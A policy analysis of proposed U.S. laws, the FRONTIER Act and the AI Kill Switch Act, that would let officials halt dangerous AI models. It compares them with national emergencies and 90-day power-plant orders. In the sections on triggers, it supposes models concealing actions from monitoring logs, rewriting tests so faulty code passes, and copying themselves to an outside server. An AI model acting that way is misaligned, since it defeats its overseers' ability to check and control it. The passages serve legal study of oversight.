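President Trump wanted $5.7 billion for a wall on the Mexican border, and Congress refused to provide it. On 15 February 2019 he declared an emergency so that he could use military construction money instead. "I didn't need to do this," he said at the announcement, explaining that he wanted to build the wall faster. The House voted 245–182 to end the emergency, and on 14 March the Senate agreed by 59–41, with 12 Republicans in favour. Under the original Act, the emergency would have ended that day, but Trump vetoed the resolution on 15 March. The House voted 248–181 to override him, 38 votes short of two-thirds. Trump vetoed a second resolution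 that autumn, and Congress again failed to override him.

The courts did not end the emergency either. Goitein says judges were generally unwilling to ask whether the emergency was real and instead asked whether particular spending laws allowed the project. Several judges ruled against Trump, but their rulings had little effect while the government appealed. President Biden ended the emergency on his first day in office, 23 months after it began. The Supreme Court then set aside the rulings without deciding who was right.

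Congress would face the same obstacle if it wanted to end a halt. Under the FRONTIER Act, the committees that receive halt orders would also receive each renewal and a report on all orders at least every six months. But Congress would get no vote, and a president who supported the Secretary could veto a bill to lift an order.

### How long national emergencies last

The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*, dated 24 June 2026, lists 91 declarations since 1979. About 51 were still in force, going by the status recorded for each, and 13 of those were more than 19 years old. Other counts of emergencies in force are lower. Goitein counted 43 in May 2024, and The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* lists 48. The number has grown since 2024, and it also depends on whether an order that expands an old emergency counts as a new one.

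The oldest emergency still in force began on 14 November 1979, ten days after Iranian students took American diplomats hostage in Tehran. Iran released the hostages in January 1981. The White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Iran* (2026), signed on 3 November, extends the emergency into its 48th year. It gives two reasons: relations with Iran "have not yet normalized", and the two countries are still carrying out agreements they made in 1981. The second reason has some merit, because those agreements created a tribunal in The Hague that still has claims to settle, but legal proceedings that have lasted 45 years are hardly an emergency.

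Some emergencies have outlasted the measures they were declared to support. President Obama ended the main provisions of a 2003 emergency about Iraqi property in 2014 but kept the emergency itself, and President Trump renewed it in May 2026. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the global tariffs that Trump had imposed under emergency powers. He ended those tariffs the same day but renewed the underlying trade emergency a month later. Renewing an emergency takes a president almost no effort, and keeping it leaves other powers available.

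An expiry date can also pass almost unnoticed. The Brennan Center notes that an emergency declared in 1995 over Iranian oil technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the renewal notice came late.

### Why sanctions are a weak comparison

Goitein found that 72 of the 79 national emergencies presidents had declared by May 2024 were solely or mainly for imposing economic sanctions on foreigners. The sanctions law requires the president to declare an emergency before imposing sanctions, so a president who wants lasting sanctions has to keep the emergency going. Congress seems content with this. In 2023 a few House members forced votes on ending several sanctions emergencies, and the House overwhelmingly voted to keep them. The targets are mostly foreign governments and officials with little political support in Washington, whereas Alder would have customers, lobbyists and a member of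 Congress from its home district.

Officials who have to make the same finding repeatedly may stop treating it as a question of fact. In 2015 President Obama formally found that the situation in Venezuela was an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, a finding the law required for sanctions. When Venezuela's president objected, an adviser to Obama said that the United States did not actually believe Venezuela threatened its security and that this was simply how the government worded such orders.

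Emergencies that do not involve sanctions are closer to a halt. The Brennan Center marks seven such declarations before 2025:

| Emergency | Declared | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Ships sailing to Cuba, after Cuba shot down civilian aircraft | March 1996 | Still in force in June 2026 |
| The 11 September attacks | September 2001 | Still in force in June 2026 |
| Hurricane Katrina | September 2005 | Bush revoked it after eight weeks |
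| Swine flu | October 2009 | Nobody renewed it |
| The southern border | February 2019 | Biden ended it after 23 months |
| COVID-19 | March 2020 | Congress and Biden ended it after three years |
| Russian ships in American ports | April 2022 | Still in force in June 2026 |

Four of the seven ended, each within about three years. That is a much better record than the Iran emergency suggests, though seven cases can't establish a rate. President Trump declared two more in January 2025, one on energy and a new one on the border, and renewed both in January 2026. Diamond notes that Trump gave no further explanation for renewing the energy emergency. The notice renewing the border emergency also covered four others and said that the circumstances behind all five were still a threat (White House, 2026).

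The emergencies that ended mostly concerned an event that passed, such as a hurricane or a pandemic, while those that continued mostly concern an adversary that is still there. A halt could resemble either kind. If the danger is a fault in Alder's safeguards, Alder can fix it, and everyone can see the change. If the danger is that the model can design a pathogen, it will still be able to do so next year, and the Secretary could honestly make the same finding every 90 days.

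Whether an emergency ends also depends on who holds office. Trump renewed the 2019 border emergency five days before he left office, and Biden ended it on his first day. In January 2025 Biden renewed an emergency about violence in the West Bank, and Trump ended it six days later. Officials can more easily end an emergency that somebody else declared, because doing so does not mean admitting a mistake. Alder might therefore have to wait for a new Secretary.

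The COVID-19 emergency is the only one that Congress has ended. Congress did so with a one-sentence law, which the U.S. Code's *Declarations of Future National Emergencies* reprints. Biden signed the law, and he had already promised to end the emergency a month later. The law is therefore weak evidence that Congress can end an emergency that the president wants to keep.

Officials may also be tempted to use a long emergency for other purposes. Bush relied on the 11 September emergency to call up reservists for the war in Iraq, and in 2017 Trump used it to address a shortage of Air Force pilots. A halt order leaves less room for this because it has to name a model and describe the danger. But the FRONTIER Act would normally extend an order to later models that Alder trains in substantial part on the halted one. Developers replace their best models within months, so after two years there might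 be little demand for the original, and renewing the order would matter mainly because it restricted Alder's newer models.

### Ninety-day orders to power plants

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act looks much more like the FRONTIER Act. It lets the Secretary of Energy order a power plant to run during an emergency, such as a sudden rise in demand or a shortage of electricity. Since 2015, an order that may conflict with environmental law has expired after 90 days at most. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time if renewal is necessary to meet the emergency and serves the public interest.

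For decades the department used this power mainly in storms, heatwaves and blackouts. In May 2025 it began using the power to stop old plants from closing. Consumers Energy, a Michigan utility, planned to shut its J.H. Campbell coal plant on 31 May, and state regulators had approved the closure three years earlier. On 23 May Energy Secretary Chris Wright ordered that the plant stay available. A week later he did the same for two units at Eddystone, near Philadelphia, the day before they were due to close.

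| Plant | First order | First renewal | Second renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| J.H. Campbell, Michigan | 23 May 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 18 November 2025 |
| Eddystone, Pennsylvania | 30 May 2025 | 28 August 2025 | 26 November 2025 |

By the end of 2025 the department had renewed both orders at every opportunity. In December it issued similar orders for coal plants in Washington State, Indiana and Colorado. Diamond reports that federal agencies have relied on the national energy emergency to keep coal plants from retiring, so the yearly renewal of that emergency was helping to support the 90-day renewals of the orders.

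The government's case is stronger than the pattern of renewals might suggest. Electricity demand is growing, partly because of data centres. In the Midwest, the price that power companies pay to reserve capacity for the summer rose from $30 per megawatt-day in 2024 to $666.50 in 2025, a sign that spare capacity was scarce. A closed plant loses its workers and fuel contracts, and reopening it could take far longer than a heatwave lasts. Pennsylvania's grid operator supported the Eddystone order.

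The critics' best evidence is the order to keep the Campbell plant open. Neither its owner, Consumers Energy, nor the regional grid operator had asked for the order, and the company had already bought a gas plant to replace Campbell. Keeping Campbell open had cost a net $80 million by the end of September 2025. Michigan, Illinois, Minnesota and several environmental groups challenged the order in the federal appeals court in Washington. They argue that an emergency has to be sudden and imminent, and that a plant closure known about for years is neither. The department argues that the law lets it act before a shortage begins. Judges would face much the same dispute under the FRONTIER Act over what counts as an "impending" risk.

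Short orders are hard to challenge in time. Before going to court, opponents must ask the department to reconsider. They have 30 days to ask and the department has 30 days to answer, so 60 days of a 90-day order can pass before anyone reaches a court. The appeals court had not ruled on Campbell by the end of 2025, when the third order was already in force. A case can continue after the order expires, because courts can review measures that are too short to litigate and likely to recur. The Supreme Court established that rule in *Southern Pacific Terminal v. ICC* (1911), which also concerned an agency's temporary order. But a ruling against an expired order does not automatically cancel the order that replaced it.

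Alder could get to court faster, because it would not have to ask the Secretary to reconsider a final order before suing. It would also have a much stronger reason to sue, because it would bear most of its own losses. Consumers Energy can recover its costs from electricity customers across much of the Midwest, so it had little to gain from fighting the order, and others had to bring the case. A Secretary may therefore find it harder to keep renewing a halt than the Campbell renewals suggest.

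Other orders under the same section have ended. In June 2025 an order for Duke Energy in the Carolinas lasted about a day, until a heatwave passed. In 2017 the department ordered two coal units at Yorktown, Virginia, to remain available because the area had too few power lines. It renewed that order every 90 days until a new line came into service in early 2019. It was clear from the beginning that the new line would make the order unnecessary, and easy to tell when that had happened. Campbell has no equivalent end point, because demand may keep growing for years.

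Plant orders and halts are also both hard to evaluate. If the lights stay on while Campbell is open, the department can say that the order worked, but the lights might have stayed on anyway. If no catastrophe follows while Alder's model is offline, that doesn't show whether the halt was necessary. The Secretary would learn more from tests of the repaired model, but an order that banned all internal use could prevent Alder from running them. The bill allows an exception for these tests, and the Secretary should normally include one.

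### The arithmetic of renewal

Office of Rep. Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets no limit on the number of renewals, so a halt could last for years. A 45-day provisional order, a 90-day final order and 19 90-day renewals add up to 1,845 days, just over five years. Keeping Alder's model offline that long would take 20 final-order periods, each with its own finding. A president needs only four renewals to keep a national emergency going for five years.

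More frequent reviews should catch more mistakes, but how many depends on how the Secretary conducts them. Suppose the danger has passed by the first renewal, and the Secretary renews anyway with probability *r*. If each renewal is decided independently with the same *r*, the chance that the needless halt lasts five years is *r*^19 with 90-day orders and *r*^4 with yearly ones.

| Chance of a needless renewal each time, *r* | Halt lasts five years with 90-day orders | Halt lasts five years with yearly orders |
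|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.1% | 24% |
| 90% | 14% | 66% |
| 99% | 83% | 96% |

90-day orders make a needless five-year halt very unlikely if the Secretary takes each review seriously. They make much less difference if the Secretary renews almost automatically. Even a Secretary with a 90% chance of renewing a needless halt at each review would renew it nine times on average, keeping it in place for more than two years.

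Treating each renewal as a separate decision probably overstates how much the reviews protect Alder. The same staff would write each finding, often by editing the last one, and a Secretary who had renewed five times would find it awkward to explain why the sixth was different. If the first needless renewal makes the rest almost certain, 19 reviews would protect Alder little better than one.

The "fresh finding" that the Office of Rep. Trahan describes is more demanding than a president's renewal notice. The department must reapply any published risk-assessment methods for each renewal. The Secretary must publish each renewal, with redactions where necessary, so outsiders can compare it with the one before. Alder can also challenge each renewal in court, whereas judges often treat a declaration of national emergency as a political question that they should not answer. If a fifth renewal repeated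 the text of the earlier ones and did not respond to Alder's new test results, a judge would have good grounds to call it arbitrary.

But a Secretary could satisfy a deferential judge by adding a few new facts at each renewal. The Secretary also decides whether to publish any assessment methods, and might be slower to publish them if doing so made renewals harder.

### Requiring Congress to vote

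Goitein wants emergencies to end unless Congress votes to continue them. Under the ARTICLE ONE Act, a bill that Republican Senator Mike Lee introduced in 2019, a national emergency would end after 30 days unless both chambers approved it. An approved emergency could last up to a year, and each further year would need another vote. Any member could force a vote, and senators could not filibuster to block it.

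This is compatible with *Chadha*, because Congress would approve an emergency through an ordinary joint resolution that the president signs. It also reverses the advantage that *Chadha* gave the president:

| | What keeps the measure in force | How Congress can end it against the president's wishes |
|---|---|---|
| National emergency now | A notice from the president every year | Two-thirds of both chambers |
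| FRONTIER Act halt | A finding by the Secretary every 90 days | Two-thirds of both chambers |
| National emergency under the ARTICLE ONE Act | Approval by both chambers after 30 days, then every year | Either chamber declines to approve it |

Members of both parties have supported the idea. Every Democrat on the Senate's homeland security committee voted for Lee's bill in 2019, and the House passed a version as part of a larger package in December 2021. None of these bills had become law when Goitein testified.

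With AI, the obvious danger is that a justified halt could end because Congress failed to act. Different parties may control the two chambers and be bargaining over something unrelated. In October 2023 the House went three weeks without a Speaker and could pass no legislation. Alder would need to persuade only one chamber to let the order lapse, and a leading AI company can afford many lobbyists. If the model then went back on sale and thieves copied it, a later vote could not undo the damage.

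Goitein answers that fast procedures prevent obstruction and that Congress can move quickly in a real crisis. That addresses a minority delaying a vote, but not a majority in one chamber voting no for a bad reason. She is also writing mainly about declarations that give the president extra powers. If one of those lapses wrongly, ordinary law may still be able to deal with the problem. If an AI halt lapses wrongly, ordinary law may offer no other way to keep a dangerous model offline, especially if the FRONTIER Act's exclusivity clause has ruled out the alternatives.

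Frequent votes in Congress make a halt more likely to lapse while it is still needed. Suppose a halt is needed for two more years, and each vote has a 5% chance of failing for unrelated reasons. With a vote every 90 days, or eight votes, the chance that the halt lapses too early is 34%. With one vote a year, it is about 10%. It would therefore make sense to keep the Secretary's 90-day findings but ask Congress to vote only once a year, starting at the end of the first year.

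A law could also treat a missed vote differently from a lost one. The halt would end if either chamber voted it down. If a chamber had not voted by the deadline, the halt could continue for 30 days, during which any member could force a vote. Congress could allow only one such extension and require a judge's approval for anything longer. Alder would get a definite end to the delay, and the public would not lose its protection just because the House could not choose a Speaker.

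Alder could raise a different objection, that members of Congress would be voting on one named company, perhaps after seeing only a classified summary of the evidence. Birch's lobbyists would have access to the same members as Alder's, and a party that disliked Alder's chief executive could vote for the halt for that reason. Requiring approval by Congress makes a permanent emergency less likely, but it may do little to prevent pretext or capture. A judge might also defer more to the Secretary once both chambers had endorsed the halt.

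### Passing a lasting halt as ordinary law

Goitein (2025), in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, points out that Congress, not the Constitution, is the main source of the president's emergency powers. Congress can therefore decide how long they last. Goitein accepts that an emergency can change the world permanently, but she thinks Congress should then change the law instead of letting the president keep renewing the emergency. Several reform bills would end any national emergency after five years, because by then the situation is no longer unexpected.

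For AI, an ordinary law could bar anyone from releasing a model with a certain dangerous ability unless it has specified safeguards. The law would apply to Birch as well as Alder, so it would be much harder to use to punish one company. Members of Congress would have to debate the rule in public and could amend it as the technology changed. A cap on renewals would give them a deadline for writing it. Five years seems far too long, because an AI model can be obsolete within one. A one-year cap would allow a final order and three renewals, though Congress might struggle to write a good rule in that time.

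A law that named Alder would be riskier. The Constitution forbids bills of attainder, laws that punish a particular person or company without a trial. Congress can sometimes act against a named company for security reasons. In 2018 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a law barring government agencies from using products made by Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company. The court found that the law's purpose was to protect government computers, not to punish the company. Taking Alder's main product away from all its customers would burden it much more than losing government sales burdened Kaspersky, so Alder would have a stronger argument.

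Ordinary laws can also outlast the need for them. Goitein acknowledges that a five-year limit might push Congress into granting lasting powers where temporary ones would do, and recommends putting expiry dates in the new laws. A new law also does not always end the old emergency. Presidents relied on emergency powers to run export controls for most of the years between 1994 and 2018, because the underlying law kept expiring. Congress passed a permanent replacement, the Export Control Reform Act, in 2018, but President Trump renewed the export control emergency in August 2025 because a few leftover provisions of the old law still depended on it. A law that replaced a halt would need to end the halt explicitly.

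Congress has a better chance of setting these limits now than it would have later. Reforming the National Emergencies Act means taking power away from a president who can veto the reform. Nobody yet holds the power that the FRONTIER Act would grant, so a president who wanted it might accept a yearly vote or a cap on renewals in exchange. Once the Secretary had the power without those limits, adding them would probably require a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto.

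## Narrow triggers and published reasons

A yearly vote or a cap on renewals would limit how long a halt lasts, while the trigger sets the conditions for starting one. A Secretary acting in good faith checks whether the facts meet the trigger, but one who wants to punish Alder starts with the company and then looks for facts that fit.

### How wording restrains an official

Narrow wording makes that search harder. Suppose ten developers have frontier models. If the trigger is "a danger to national security", officials could truthfully claim something like that about eight of them, probably including Alder. If the trigger is otherwise unavailable help with a biological weapon, perhaps two models qualify. Unless Alder's is one of them, the Secretary has to sign a false statement and find technical staff who will support it or at least keep quiet. Some of them may refuse, and a judge could end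 up reading their emails.

If Alder's model is one of the two, even a very narrow trigger won't stop the Secretary from halting it and leaving the other running. The Secretary will have more models to choose from as more become able to help with a weapon.

Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), federal judges have decided for themselves what a statute means instead of accepting an agency's reasonable reading, but they still tend to defer to agencies on technical predictions. A Secretary would therefore have little room to redefine "property" but wide discretion in estimating how likely a disaster is. Under the FRONTIER Act, however, judges could not hear most arguments about the trigger before a final order, so the Secretary's reading could prevail for the first 45 days.

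### The FRONTIER Act's trigger

The text before the U.S. House of Representatives builds the trigger from two definitions. An imminent catastrophic risk is a "present or impending" catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

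- It gives help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or a user.

| Wording | What it leaves out | How an official could stretch it |
|---|---|---|
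| "Foreseeable and material risk" | Dangers nobody could predict, and trivial ones | Act on a one-in-a-thousand chance, since the bill sets no minimum |
| "Materially contribute" | Harm in which the model played a negligible part | Treat routine coding help as an important cause |
| More than 50 people or $1 billion | Smaller disasters, and falls in share prices | Predict a bigger disaster |
| "Serious injury" | Minor injuries | Count psychological harm, since the bill does not define the term |
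| "Single incident" | Small harms that add up, such as a million separate $2,000 frauds | Call a series of linked attacks one incident |
| The three behaviours | Fatal mistakes by a supervised model | Call a mistake an evasion of control |
| "Present or impending" | Dangers that may arise only with later models | Say that the risk exists today, even if the disaster is years away |

"Present or impending" is probably the easiest phrase to stretch. In ordinary English, an imminent danger is about to happen, but the bill's test is whether the risk is present, and a risk can be present long before any harm. If Alder's model could help a terrorist build a pathogen over the next three years, the risk exists now. Alder could cite *Bond v. United States* (2014), in which the Supreme Court relied partly on the ordinary meaning of "chemical weapon" to narrow a very broad statutory definition. A judge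 might similarly hold that an imminent risk must involve harm that is close in time. The sponsors could settle the question by requiring a material risk of harm within a stated period, such as the 90 days of a final order.

The power may be too narrow in one respect. The definition of catastrophic risk includes storing a model, but the Secretary can halt only development, deployment and internal use. If thieves were about to copy Alder's weights from a badly guarded server, halting those activities might not prevent the theft. The Secretary could pressure Alder by forbidding all use until it secured the server, but that would be a clumsy way to improve security.

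The trigger also does not depend on a model's benefits. The bill's licensed verifiers would judge whether the anticipated benefits outweigh the catastrophic risk, but section 8 does not require the Secretary to do so. A model could therefore pass its assessment and still qualify for a halt. Leaving out the benefits is defensible in an emergency, when the only estimate of them would probably come from the developer.

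### A definition borrowed from a disclosure law

Most of the definition comes from SB 53, a California law in force since January 2026, where it determines what developers must disclose about their safety practices. New York and Illinois have adopted similar definitions. One criticism of the FRONTIER Act is that its sponsors have not explained why a definition written for disclosure rules also suits a shutdown.

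This criticism is sound both where the definition is loose and where it is tight. If "foreseeable and material" covers too much, a developer under SB 53 writes some unnecessary paragraphs, but a developer under the FRONTIER Act could lose its main product. The list of behaviours may cover too little. A model that helps run a chemical plant under supervision could make a mistake that kills 200 people without assisting with a weapon, committing the equivalent of a crime or evading anyone's control. The Secretary could not halt it under section 8.

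The federal trigger in the FRONTIER Act departs from SB 53 on one of the points most likely to matter. SB 53 covers "expert-level assistance" with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The FRONTIER Act adds cyber weapons and covers any assistance that is not publicly available, which could include a fairly modest hint. This weakens a possible defense of the trigger, that developers would know roughly what it means because they already test for the risks in SB 53.

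### The AI Kill Switch Act's trigger

Under the other bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, the Secretary of Homeland Security can act only after a covered incident has happened, not on a forecast of one. This makes it harder to invent a danger, because outsiders can usually check whether an incident happened, for example whether ten people died.

The harm threshold, 10 deaths or $100 million, is much lower than the FRONTIER Act's. It also counts economic damage of any kind, so a failure that cost shops $100 million in sales would qualify even without physical damage. Injuries count only through their financial cost. The model's conduct must be "unintended by a developer or operator", which seems to exclude a terrorist who runs a model, because he intends what it does. An official could reply that the conduct qualifies as long as the developer did not intend it.

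The bigger problem is that some incidents require no harm. A model causes such an incident if it conceals "a capability, intention, or action" from a monitoring mechanism, and the bill does not say that the action must be important. If Alder's coding agent deleted a file by mistake and left this out of the log that a monitoring program reads, that would arguably be concealment. A model also causes an incident by pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, as a coding agent does when it rewrites a test so that its faulty program passes.

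A Secretary with a grudge might therefore need only Alder's logs, and could subpoena them under the bill. Most large developers would probably have similar incidents, so the Secretary could choose which one to target, much as a police officer who follows any car long enough will see a traffic offence. An order must be proportionate to the "nature and immediacy" of the incident, so a judge should strike down a full shutdown over a missing log entry, but a milder restriction might survive and still spoil a launch.

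A trigger based on a past incident is also a poor test for when to end a halt, because the incident will always have occurred. If Alder repairs its model, the FRONTIER Act's trigger is no longer met, but the AI Kill Switch Act's trigger is still met ten years later. Alder could then argue that the order has become excessive only under the proportionality requirement.

LawAI defended numerical thresholds in comments on a California report about frontier models. It conceded that setting a speed limit at 65 miles per hour rather than 66 is somewhat arbitrary, but argued that thresholds help keep rules narrow. Thresholds work best when someone can measure the quantity. Police can measure a car's speed, and officials can count deaths after an accident. But the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 50 is part of a prediction, and one honest expert might expect a flaw to kill 5 people while another expects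 the same flaw to kill 5,000.

Even so, both bills are more precise than two proposals from November. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy released an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which would allow officials to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". The Bureau of AI objects that this phrase, like California's "emergency", requires judgement rather than measurement, and that the published summaries do not specify what evidence would be enough. The legislative text may still specify this.

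### A model that escapes and harms no one

Suppose one of Alder's models, during ordinary work inside the company, copies itself to a rented server and runs there for two days. The copy does no damage, and Alder's staff find and delete it, but they can't explain why the model made it.

The AI Kill Switch Act's trigger is clearly met, and the Secretary of Homeland Security could act as soon as the department found out. Under the FRONTIER Act, Alder would have to report a loss of control within 72 hours, even though nobody was hurt. For a halt, the Secretary of Commerce would also have to find a material risk that an escape could lead to mass casualties or $1 billion in damage. That finding is plausible if the model is very good at hacking, but would otherwise be a guess.

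Requiring that extra finding protects Alder from a halt over a harmless oddity, but it could also make officials wait while a dangerous model has another chance to escape. Suppose a 45-day halt costs $500 million and a later disaster would cost $20 billion. If the chance of that disaster is one in 200, the expected harm is $100 million and the halt is not worthwhile. If the chance is one in 20, the expected harm is $1 billion and the halt is worthwhile. After a single unexplained escape, nobody could confidently say which probability was closer.

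A smaller order avoids some of this difficulty. If keeping the model off the internet for two weeks costs $20 million and removes half the danger, the order is worthwhile at either probability. The FRONTIER Act allows orders that narrow, but only after the Secretary has found an imminent catastrophic risk. Congress could let an escape alone justify two weeks of confinement and require the full finding for anything more. This would also limit the damage a hostile official could do with a trivial incident.

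The sponsors may be moving in this direction. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that, after the Hugging Face break-in, co-sponsor Suhas Subramanyam wanted new language on containing models. The Bureau of AI says the revised bill would add civil penalties for near misses. A fine could punish carelessness without taking a product away from its users, but a developer that expects a fine for every near miss has less reason to look for near misses.

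### What the Secretary has to write down

A written finding commits the Secretary to one account of the danger. Under *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), courts judge an agency's decision by the reasons it gave when it acted, not by reasons its lawyers think of later, so a judge can test the Secretary's stated reasons against the record. A specific finding also lets other people compare cases, which a phrase like "an unacceptable cyber risk" would not. If the Secretary writes that Alder's model produced working attack code in 30 of 100 attempts, anyone who knows that Birch's model did so in 40 can ask why Birch's model is still on sale.

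The FRONTIER Act would produce these records:

| Event | What the Secretary must write | Who gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Provisional order | The preliminary basis, the restrictions and the rescission criteria | The developer, and four committees of Congress within 3 days |
| Final order or renewal | The same restrictions and criteria, plus the factual basis, the main reasons and any required technical assessment | The developer, the four committees within 3 days, and the public |
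| Refusal to lift an order | The reasons | The developer |
| Decision to lift an order | The reasons | The developer, the public, and the four committees within 7 days |
| Lapse of an order | A notice of the lapse and its basis | The four committees within 7 days |

One weak point in these requirements is that the final order does not have to rest on the same danger as the provisional one. A Secretary could halt Alder's model over hacking, find nothing in 40 days of testing, and then issue a final order citing pathogens. The committees would see that the reason had changed, but the public would see only the second reason.

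The technical assessment depends on published methods, and it is unclear when the Secretary would publish any. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, an analysis of the bill, points out that a single line in the definitions creates the post of Under Secretary for AI Security, on which much of the law relies. A new office without a clear structure could take years to produce methods, so a deadline for the first set would help.

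The bill does not require the rescission criteria to be measurable, so they could be very useful or nearly worthless. Alder would know what to build if the criterion were "Government testers succeed with this technique in fewer than 1 of 100 attempts." With a criterion like "The Secretary is satisfied that the model is safe," it would have no such guidance, and though it could still argue that the danger had passed, it would have no agreed test to point to.

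Even an honest Secretary has a reason to prefer vague criteria. Once Alder meets the criteria, the Secretary must lift the order, even if officials now think they were too weak. The limit on repeat provisional orders would then make it hard to halt the model again. Officials write the first criteria when they know least about the problem, so they will want to keep some discretion. Congress could make it safer to start with specific criteria by allowing one published revision, with reasons, during the first 45 days.

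The AI Kill Switch Act requires much less. The Secretary of Homeland Security must report to Congress on the incident, the actions ordered and the company, but the bill sets no deadline for the report and does not require anyone to publish the order.

### Secrecy and the public

The FRONTIER Act does not require the Secretary to publish a provisional order, even after it lapses, and sets no deadline for publishing a final one. Section 8 does not forbid Alder to publish an order itself. Anthropic announced the June shutdown within hours, although the public saw Lutnick's letter only through leaks. But Alder may not want to tell its customers that the government expects its model to cause a catastrophe. If the order covers a model that only Alder's own staff use, customers will not notice its removal.

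Some secrecy is justified. A detailed finding could teach readers how to get past a model's safeguards, reveal how an intelligence agency learned that foreign spies were using the model, or expose Alder's trade secrets to Birch. The bill therefore allows redactions to prevent these harms and to protect public safety generally. The Secretary must describe what kind of material is missing and justify leaving it out. The rule is sensible, but an official hiding a pretext could redact the test scores and cite public safety.

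The danger of teaching attackers a technique is smaller when the halted model is completely offline, because they can no longer use the technique on it. The danger is greatest when the same technique works on Birch's model, which is still on sale. The case for secrecy can therefore be strongest when publication would reveal unequal treatment.

One compromise is a public summary with a sealed annex. Within a week of any order, the Secretary would publish the model's name, the type of danger, the restrictions, the criteria for rescinding the order and whether officials had tested comparable models. The annex would contain the technique, the intelligence and the rivals' results. Judges, the four committees and Alder's security-cleared lawyers could read it. The bill already allows a classified annex for Congress, so the main changes would be the additional readers and the public summary.

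American law already has similar arrangements. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the D.C. Circuit held that a Chinese-owned company, which President Obama had ordered to sell wind farm projects near a naval site, had a right to see the unclassified evidence and answer it. Since 2015, the government has also had to release redacted versions of significant opinions from the secret court that approves intelligence surveillance, or a summary when it cannot release the opinion itself.

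Congress could also delay publication instead of forgoing it. Security researchers often give a company 90 days to fix a software flaw before describing it publicly. A halt law could similarly require full publication 90 days after an order ends, unless a judge agrees that the material is still dangerous. The reasons for a provisional order would then come out within months even if the Secretary let it lapse to avoid a lawsuit.

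### How the devices compare

| Device | Pretext | Capture | Permanence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow forecast trigger | Useful, unless the developer's model really meets it | Weak, because a rival can report a real flaw | Useful if officials must show the danger again at each renewal |
| Past-incident trigger | Useful against invented dangers, weak against trivial incidents | Fairly useful, because a rival's test result is not enough | Very weak, because the incident will always have occurred |
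| Written finding | Useful, because the reasons can't change later | Weak, unless it names who supplied the evidence | Fairly useful, because copied findings are easy to spot |
| Assessment by published methods | Strong if officials also test rivals' models | Strong if rivals did not write the methods | Strong, because a repaired model can pass |
| Rescission criteria | Weak, because a short halt can do the damage | Weak, because a rival may have suggested them | Strong if they are measurable |
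| Publication | Useful for final orders, absent for provisional ones | Useful if it reveals the source of the evidence | Useful, because outsiders can compare renewals |
| Notice to Congress | Useful early, if the committees press for answers | Weak, unless members ask about rivals | Fairly weak, because members can't easily end a halt |

If Congress did not want to make the department test every comparable model, it could still guard against pretext by requiring the department to state in each order whether it had done so, and why any models that failed were still available. In an emergency, the department may have to say on the first day that nobody has tested Birch's model yet. Alder's lawyers could then ask for that test at the hearing, and the department would have to report the result in the final order or state that it still had not tested the model.

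## What inspectors general can and cannot catch

If the department tells Alder at the hearing that nobody has tested Birch's model, Alder can't check whether that is true, but an inspector general can. Inspectors general can search internal files, interview staff and, under the Inspector General Act of 1978, subpoena documents from companies, including Birch. If they find a particularly serious abuse, they must tell the Secretary at once, and the Secretary must pass their report to Congress within seven days.

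Inspectors general can't lift a halt or make the Secretary follow a recommendation. Most can't compel testimony from people outside their department, including officials who have resigned. They also can't investigate other agencies, which would have mattered in June 2026. The Commerce Department's inspector general could have looked into why Lutnick sent his letter to Anthropic, but not into what the Treasury, the NSA or the White House did beforehand, and the White House has no inspector general of its own.

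Neither the AI Kill Switch Act nor section 8 of the FRONTIER Act text before the U.S. House of Representatives gives inspectors general a specific task. But section 8 bars only courts from early review, so if a Secretary let a provisional order lapse, an inspector general might be the only independent official who ever read the whole file.

### The warning about tariff exemptions

The Commerce Department's inspector general began auditing the steel and aluminium tariff exemptions in October 2018, seven months after the programme opened. Domestic producers who objected to an exemption request stood to gain customers if the department refused it.

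A year later, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Certain Communications by Department Officials Suggest Improper Influence* (2019) warned that officials had been discussing pending requests with interested companies off the record. None of the more than 100 meetings and phone calls the auditors examined had an official record of the subjects discussed. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs export controls, had changed one of its criteria within days of hearing from an objector. The auditors found no evidence that companies on the other side knew about the message or had a chance to respond. Officials had also reconsidered several approved exemptions at an objector's request, although the rules allowed no appeals, but the auditors had no evidence that officials reversed any of them.

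This shows that objectors had access to officials, but it doesn't show that the access changed the decisions. Because nobody kept notes, the auditors could describe only an appearance of improper influence. An official who wanted to help Birch could hinder a similar review by phoning instead of emailing.

The bureau responded to the warning four weeks later by telling its staff to record and publish all communications with interested companies about the merits of a request. But the inspector general did not check whether staff obeyed.

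The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Decisions on Exclusions from Section 232 Tariffs Were Not Transparent* (2021) reports on a full audit that took 27 months and tested 115 of the 9,282 decided exclusion requests that had drawn objections. In 47 cases, trade officials had recommended refusal although the objector's information was missing or incomplete. In 67, they had not documented why they thought American producers could supply enough of the product. In one case, two of the department's experts recommended approval, but the final recommendation was to refuse, and officials could not explain the change. An inspector general could look for the same kind of disagreement under the FRONTIER Act, which lets the Secretary overrule the Under Secretary for AI Security.

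The two agencies involved said the findings relied on limited, old data and questioned the auditors' objectivity. Some of this criticism was fair, because the auditors had picked 15 of the cases for looking risky and the audit did not cover an online system introduced in June 2019. But the randomly chosen cases had much the same problems, and the new system would not make officials write down their reasons.

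### The review of FBI surveillance

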